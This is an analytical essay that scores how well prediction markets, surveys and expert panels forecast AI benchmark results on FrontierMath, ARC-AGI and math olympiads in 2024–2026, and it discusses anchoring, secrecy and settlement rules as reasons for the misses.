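Another Manifold market, on the year's top publicly reported score, had looser rules that required only a rough consensus among experts. A copy stored on 6 December, five days before GPT-5.2, shows it at 55% for a score of 40% or more. The October prices on the main market add up to only 27% for the same outcome. One trader had posted the 49% score in the comments, and another asked why the price was so different from that of a similar market. The disagreement about pooling may explain the difference. If traders saw a 27% chance of an ordinary score of 40% or more, a price of 55% would mean they gave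 the 49% score about a 38% chance of counting. News between October and December could also explain some of the gap.

Even single-attempt scores depended on the test conditions. GPT-5 scored 25% under Epoch AI's usual limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times as many. Epoch AI then announced that it would raise the limit for other models, so part of the rise from o3's 18.7% to 40.7% may have come from the higher limit.

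Some markets resolved based on scores reported by companies. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved YES on 31 January 2025 because OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini. No single run on Epoch AI's tests had reached that level by mid-October.

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in FrontierMath's three original tiers, which the forecasts were about, and removed 5 others, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these made up 43% of the original 300 problems. As late as October 2025, Epoch AI had used 10% as a cautious figure for the share of faulty problems. The errors tended to lower scores, since a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that the corrections raised scores across the board but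 left the rankings broadly the same.

How much the corrections would have raised the final score of 2025 depends on how many problems had errors that made a correct answer impossible. Some corrections may have fixed only minor faults. If a fifth of the problems had been impossible, a score of 40.7% on the whole test would correspond to 51% on the rest, about what the survey's later respondents had predicted. Those respondents would then have judged the models correctly but been wrong about the test. If more than a fifth had been impossible, no model could have scored 80%, and the traders who paid 35% or more for that outcome could not have won.

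### The ARC grand prize

ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that nobody claimed the grand prize in 2025, so the Manifold market that had stood at 49% four days before the o3 announcement resolved NO. Its price had fallen well before the end of the year. An undated copy of Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* lists it at 9% among related markets.

The December forecast of 49% has a Brier score of 0.24 and a surprise of just under one bit, about the same as a coin toss. In hindsight, the contest's move to ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 explains much of the fall in the market's forecast. The market covered the original puzzles, and after the move entrants had no obvious way to claim the old prize.

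Open systems were also still a long way from 85% on the original puzzles. Among the research that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), thousands of times fewer than a large language model. A method in which an open language model learned from its own attempts at writing programs reached 52%. The ARChitects had won the 2024 contest with 53.5%, though on a different set of tasks. O3 had shown that 85% was possible with enough computing, but a year later no open system could do it on a small budget.

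ARC Prize attributed the remaining gap in accuracy mainly to engineering, and the gap in efficiency to a lack of new ideas. Traders on Manifold also seem to have expected the prize to last beyond 2025, because a separate market on whether anyone would claim it before January 2027 was at 30% when the older one was at 9%.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 was initially a much harder test for AI. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3% on it. In that year's contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and NVARC won with 24.03% on the private tasks. Companies' models did much better outside the contest, at a higher cost. These are the scores that ARC Prize had verified when it announced the winners.

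| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $30 |

Poetiq built the last system without training a new model. Its software had Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, then repeatedly check and revise it. This raised the score by 23 points and the cost almost fortyfold. ARC Prize calls such methods refinement loops. They work well on these puzzles because a program can test a proposed rule against the example grids. Greenblatt had used a similar check with GPT-4o a year earlier.

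Forecasters on Good Judgment Open did much better than in 2024. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) shows a final crowd forecast of 54% for a score between 20% and 30%, the correct range. The crowd gave 28% to a score between 30% and 45%, and 13% to one between 15% and 20%. The surprise was 0.9 bits, compared with 5.6 in 2024.

Only 17 people took part, compared with 45 in 2024. They could watch the contest's leaderboard until 3 November, so they were largely forecasting whether the leaders would stay ahead and keep their scores. If NVARC had been ineligible, as the leading team was in 2024, the winning score would have been 16.53%, from the second-placed ARChitects. The crowd had given the range containing that score a 13% chance.

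In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 people forecast the leading score on the contest's public leaderboard at the end of August. The median forecast was 23.95%, with quartiles of 21.96% and 26.68%, and an 8.7% chance of a score above 30%. The median is within a tenth of a point of NVARC's winning score, but this is partly a coincidence, because the question covered a different leaderboard two months before the contest ended. It also closed to new forecasts on 1 August, so forecasters had to look only one month ahead. The surviving copy shows no resolution.

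Manifold's traders expected more from the contest. In the market on score ranges, 29 traders gave a 23% chance to a score between 20% and 30%, and a 33% chance to one between 30% and 40%. The median comes to about 37%, 13 points above the contest result but very close to Claude Opus 4.5's score. Some traders may have had the best commercial models in mind.

The prices were inconsistent with each other. In the market for ranges, the prices of those at 50% and above added up to about 25%, while a separate Manifold market on that outcome was at 16% in the same copy. A trader could have sold at the higher price and bought at the lower one, but there was little to gain because total trading in the first market was Ṁ12,000.

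The other market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, had 55 traders and stood at 17% in a copy saved on 14 July 2025. Its title seemed to cover any AI system, but its rules referred to the winner of the contest's top-score prize. A trader pointed out the mismatch in the comments and suggested that a commercial model might score much higher than the contest entries. Two traders then worked out that only open-source systems limited to $50 of computing would count.

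Under that reading, NO was correct by a wide margin, since the contest winner scored less than half of what YES required. The 17% price was therefore a good forecast of the contest. Under the broader reading, Poetiq's 54% would have made the answer YES, and 17% would have been far too low.

The commercial scores may overstate what the models can do with unfamiliar puzzles. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while working on a puzzle, correctly matched the numbers in the grids to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its training data had evidently included a lot of ARC material. ARC Prize believes that this familiarity helped the newest models on both versions of the benchmark, but it could not tell by how much, or whether their developers had intended it.

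## Whether the crowds underpredicted, and why

Almost all forecasts made years before the results were too low. The record is mixed for forecasts made closer to the results, and most FrontierMath forecasts made after the o3 announcement were too high. Crowds tended to underestimate the best score any AI would reach, but to overestimate how entrants would do in a contest that required open-source code and limited computing power.

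The table lists sixteen forecasts, roughly from the longest horizon to the shortest. The 2022 olympiad forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The last column shows how far each forecast missed, in bits of surprise for probabilities, as a percentile for dates, and in points for scores.

| Platform and question | Forecasters | Time before the outcome | Forecast | Outcome | Miss |
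|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, olympiad gold, superforecasters | 169 with the experts | almost 3 years | 2.3% | Yes | too low, 5.4 bits |
| 2022 tournament, olympiad gold, experts | 169 with the superforecasters | almost 3 years | 8.6% | Yes | too low, 3.5 bits |
| AI Digest survey, FrontierMath, before o3 | about 118 | 12 to 13 months | about 11% | 40.7% | too low, 30 points |
| Metaculus, FrontierMath, before o3 | 5 | 12 to 13 months | 14% | 40.7% | too low, 27 points |
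| Manifold, ARC grand prize by end of 2025 | 202 | 12 months | 49% | No | too high, 1.0 bits |
| AI Digest survey, FrontierMath, after o3 | about 235 | 11 to 12 months | about 50% | 40.7% | too high, 10 points |
| Manifold, FrontierMath, February 2025 | 14 | 10 months | about 56% | 40.7% | too high, 15 points |
| Metaculus, FrontierMath, February 2025 | 15 | 10 months | 65.7% | 40.7% | too high, 25 points |
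| Manifold, olympiad gold (Jack's market) | 52 | over 5 months | 77% | Yes | 0.4 bits |
| Metaculus, any AI at 85% on ARC-AGI | 4 | under 5 months | July 2026 | December 2024 | too late, 11th percentile |
| Manifold, FrontierMath, October 2025 | 113 | 2 months | below 35% | 40.7% | too low, at least 6 points |
| Manifold, olympiad gold (Chen's market) | 2,900 | 1 week | 45% | Yes | 1.2 bits |
| Good Judgment Open, ARC Prize 2024 | 45 | final forecast | 2% on the winning range | 53.5% | too high, 5.6 bits |
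| Good Judgment Open, ARC Prize 2025 | 17 | final forecast | 54% on the winning range | 24.03% | 0.9 bits |
| Manifold, ARC Prize 2025 | 29 | undated copy | about 37% | 24.03% | too high, 13 points |
| Metaculus, informatics gold | 40 | undated copy | February 2026 | February 2025 | too late, below the 25th percentile |

Seven of the sixteen forecasts were too low or too late, and six were too high. In the other three, the crowd gave the actual outcome a probability between 45% and 77%. The count alone is weak evidence of whether the crowds underpredicted, because six of the sixteen forecasts concern the single score of 40.7%, and two more are forecasts of the same olympiad gold by two halves of one tournament.

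### The pattern by horizon

Forecasts made years ahead all badly underestimated AI's progress on the olympiad. Yudkowsky's 16% was the highest of the early figures with a firm date, and the result was still a surprise of 2.6 bits. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and in 2022 AI reached the score the crowd had predicted for 2025. Nearly all of these misses had the same cause, better language models, so the misses are not independent evidence.

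Whether forecasts made a few months to a year ahead were too low or too high depended on what the question covered. Before the o3 announcement, the survey and both Metaculus questions asked about any AI, and all three crowds were too pessimistic. Three of the four forecasts about ARC Prize contests were too high. The contests excluded closed models and very large amounts of computing, which had produced the surprises elsewhere. O3's 87.5% score cost an estimated $456,000, while an entrant in 2025 had about $50 of computing for the whole test.

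After o3, forecasters of FrontierMath overshot by 10 to 25 points. Forecasters had also overshot after the earlier surprise on MATH. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Google published its score of 50.3%, and drew 60 forecasters. In Metaculus' record of the result, the median forecast for mid-2023 is 76.3% and the lower quartile 70.7%, but the best score was 69.6%. Both times, forecasters had just seen the top score jump and expected more progress over the next year than there was. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the overshoot on MATH was under 7 points.

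### Forecasts that were not too low

The ARC grand prize is evidence against the claim that forecasters "again underpredicted" AI. In December 2024 traders gave it a 49% chance of being claimed, and nobody won it. The price had dropped to 12% in a copy that Manifold stored on 29 October 2025. Traders have since become hopeful again. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, which requires an open-source system to score 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, was at 45% with 83 traders in a copy stored on 17 June 2026.

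Some forecasts in the AI Digest survey were also too high. Epoch AI reports that the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible average across its seven tasks.

General optimism about AI did not help either. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). If forecasts had been too low simply because forecasters doubted AI, the optimists should have been more accurate.

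In the olympiad markets, the fall in price before the contest is better evidence of an error than the Yes that followed a price of 45%, which is an ordinary event. Jack's market stood at 77% in a copy stored at the end of January 2025 and at 38% in one stored on 9 July. If a market is fair, its price today is the average of the prices it could have later. Let *p* be the chance that a market at 77% ever falls to 38%. The contract is worth 38% if the price falls that far and at most 100% if it doesn't. So 77 ≤ 38*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at most about 37%. Since a gold still has a 38% chance after the fall, a fair market at 77% would drop to 38% and then end in a Yes at most about 14% of the time.

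If the price reached 26% during the contest week, as one commenter remembered, the same calculation gives 8%. Either figure makes it somewhat likely that traders sold too readily in the spring and summer, but this is not strong evidence, because nobody would have singled out this price history if the contest had ended without a gold.

### Four explanations

Anchoring on the current record best explains the long-range misses, and settlement rules explain most of the gaps between platforms. Secrecy inside AI companies affected forecasts over weeks or months. Small crowds made forecasts erratic, but not consistently low.

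**Secrecy.** Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote, in the thread that Willison quotes, that people at a leading AI company usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else. Some people at OpenAI and ARC Prize must have known o3's scores before the announcement on 20 December, while AI Digest's survey was already collecting answers. Anyone who knew that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath would have seen that a forecast of 11% was too low for the end of the following year. If the early respondents had known, they would presumably have answered as the later ones did, and their forecast would have been 10 points too high instead of 30 points too low.

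But companies are known to hold unpublished results, and the respondents could have raised their forecasts for that reason alone, without knowing what the results were.

Secrecy explains less about the olympiad forecasts. Brown presented the gold as an exception to his rule, because the result was so new that it surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, had told its executives to expect bronze or silver, so traders who gave gold a 45% chance were no more pessimistic than he was. Secrecy explains even less about the 2022 forecasts, because no company then had a system near olympiad gold to hide. Google's score on the MATH benchmark was public that summer, but many superforecasters didn't use it.

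One possible cause is anchoring. Respondents who saw a record of 2% on FrontierMath expected 11% a year later. The survey's revenue question gives a rough estimate of how much a bad starting figure contributes to such errors. It asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The current value it gave, $4.7 billion, relied on an old figure for OpenAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

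Epoch AI estimates that revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent forecast 3.4 times the printed figure, and 3.4 times Epoch's figure is about $22 billion. An up-to-date figure would have closed about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the result. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8. Respondents were also overconfident, since only 57.7% of their 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question on the survey.

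An anchor can also raise a forecast, as OpenAI's 24% for o3 probably did. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-engineering benchmark, the median forecast was too high even though some of the more cautious respondents were still reasoning from the old record of 55% instead of o3's 71.7%.

People may also judge a benchmark by how hard it is for humans. This would make them too pessimistic about FrontierMath, which takes experts hours, and too optimistic about ARC-AGI, which children can manage. The 11% for FrontierMath and the 49% for the grand prize fit this explanation, but the rest of the survey doesn't. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and the median forecast was 13 points too low. Epoch AI found that cautious respondents thought a model would need visual skills that language models lack, although a program can do many of the tasks without looking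 at the screen. Scores on RE-Bench, whose research engineering tasks take skilled people hours, came out almost exactly as forecast.

The Metaculus questions on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath had only 4 to 22 forecasters, and their medians moved a lot. The FrontierMath median was 14% before o3, 65.7% in a copy of the question stored on 22 February 2025, and 43.4% in a copy stored on 25 March. The last estimate, from 22 people, was 42.4%. The March median was within three points of the final score at least nine months ahead, so the accuracy of the last estimate need not have come from forecasters who had already seen GPT-5.2's result. But the two stored copies, a month apart, differ by 22 points, so any one of these medians is weak evidence.

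However, larger groups made the same errors. Before o3, the survey's median was even further off than the median of five people on Metaculus. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants and missed by more than any of the small crowds did. Combining forecasts does improve accuracy, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all participants beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation. But a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, and the errors about AI were mostly in the same direction.

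Many prices that look like forecasts of AI progress partly reflected the markets' settlement rules. Real-money traders gave an olympiad gold about a 30% chance when Manifold's traders gave it about 69%, and the narrower rules on Kalshi and Polymarket can account for that difference. Manifold's market on a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 is a clearer example. Its first title didn't make it obvious that only entries to the prize contest counted, but its final title, *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, included the restriction. The price fell from 17% in July to 6% by late October, and the market settled as NO on 5 December 2025 with 78 traders. Poetiq's score of 54% didn't count because it was achieved outside the contest.

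Traders continued to face such problems in 2026. On 24 February, the creator of Manifold's market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* ruled that a "model" must work without agents. The next day, the creator allowed general-purpose software around a model, but not software built for ARC-AGI. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had by then scored 84.6%, close enough to 90% for the definition to matter.

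Resolution rules can't explain the forecasts in the 2022 tournament or the FrontierMath survey, where nobody was trading and the wording was fairly plain. They explain market prices only to the extent that traders read them, and at least one trader didn't when OpenAI announced o3.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of a monthly survey of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The 339 experts include highly cited AI researchers, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more, a score that Murphy and colleagues count as saturating the benchmark.

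The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%. Superforecasters largely agreed with the experts across the survey, but where they differed, they tended to expect less progress, as they had in 2022.

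Manifold's traders expected much faster progress on FrontierMath than the experts did. In a copy stored on 12 July 2025, Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* priced 2025 at 16%, 2026 at 41% and 2027 at 26%. Together, these prices imply an 83% chance that AI would reach 80% by the end of 2027, a higher score than the median expert expected in 2030. The market had only 41 traders, and AI didn't reach 80% in 2025. However, Epoch AI projected in October 2025 that the score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, which is close to the traders' timetable and about four years ahead of the experts'.

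The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an early check on the panel's fourth round, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and cited the 2022 tournament as an earlier case.

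A reader pointed out in the comments that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than the earlier models had managed together. With so few problems, its score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was. The forecast looks like anchoring, since the median of 14% is about two problems, which means the median expert expected the best model to solve only one more in a year.

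The Forecasting Research Institute's claim is well supported, but only for the few benchmarks it has been able to check. Experts' forecasts of AI's electricity use or the number of work hours it assists may have been right. In the 2022 tournament, the experts who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a check

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, which gave forecasters who knew the record of 2024 and 2025 a new benchmark to predict. It replaces the earlier grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no training solved all 135 games, and the best AI model scored 0.37%.

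The score for each level is a human player's number of moves divided by the AI's, squared. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1% for the level. The human baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could count for more than 100%. One trader on Manifold finished a game in 469 moves against a baseline of 577, but scored only 76.6% because they did badly on a couple of levels and got no extra credit for beating the baseline on others.

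Manifold's market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had 26 traders. In an undated copy from between mid-April and mid-June 2026, it gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on 3 September. If the traders' probability for the second half of 2026 is spread evenly, that date falls at about the 28th percentile of their forecast. The result was no great surprise, coming a little earlier than the crowd's median date of late December.

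Manifold's forecast was far bolder than the survey's in 2024. Survey respondents expected the FrontierMath record to rise from 2% to 11% in a year, while Manifold's traders gave about even odds that the ARC-AGI-3 record would rise from below 1% to 50% within the year. The traders had seen scores on two earlier versions of ARC-AGI go from very low to high, and they don't seem to have anchored on the third version's low score. The market was tiny, though, with Ṁ1,500 of trading, and one good forecast isn't enough to show that crowds have learned.

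No copy from after September shows how the market settled, but its rules rely on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, so the July contract should almost certainly settle as NO and the January one as YES. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* changed the baseline to the median player and let a single level count for up to 115%. ARC Prize estimated that this would raise scores by about half a point. The market's creator was annoyed, because people had traded on the old scoring, but accepted the new scores since ARC Prize didn't publish scores under the old method.

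A related dispute concerned the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested an earlier model. Chollet answered that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but software designed for the benchmark was not. ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9% with one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

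Astra passed 50% on both harnesses, so the choice of harness didn't affect the 50% market. On Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, 22 traders had argued at length about harnesses. The market had OpenAI as the favourite at 32%, ahead of Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%.

The choice may matter a lot for Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which stood at 16% with 75 traders in a copy stored on 1 May. It resolves YES if ARC Prize finds by the end of the year that a model has matched or beaten the human baseline. One trader put the chance below 1%. Another pointed out that, under the original scoring, an AI could reach the baseline only by doing at least as well as the second-best person on every level. A third expected AI to finish most of the games by December but score only 4% to 25% because it would waste moves. Before the launch, ARC Prize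 also expected AI to need many more moves than people, even on games it could solve.

Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize wrote that the model had surpassed human parity in action efficiency, which is a good argument for YES. But the highest score on ARC Prize's table is 99.9%, a tenth of a point below the baseline, and the like-for-like score is 62.7%. The 16% price would be a good forecast if the question resolved NO, while a YES would be a surprise of 2.6 bits.
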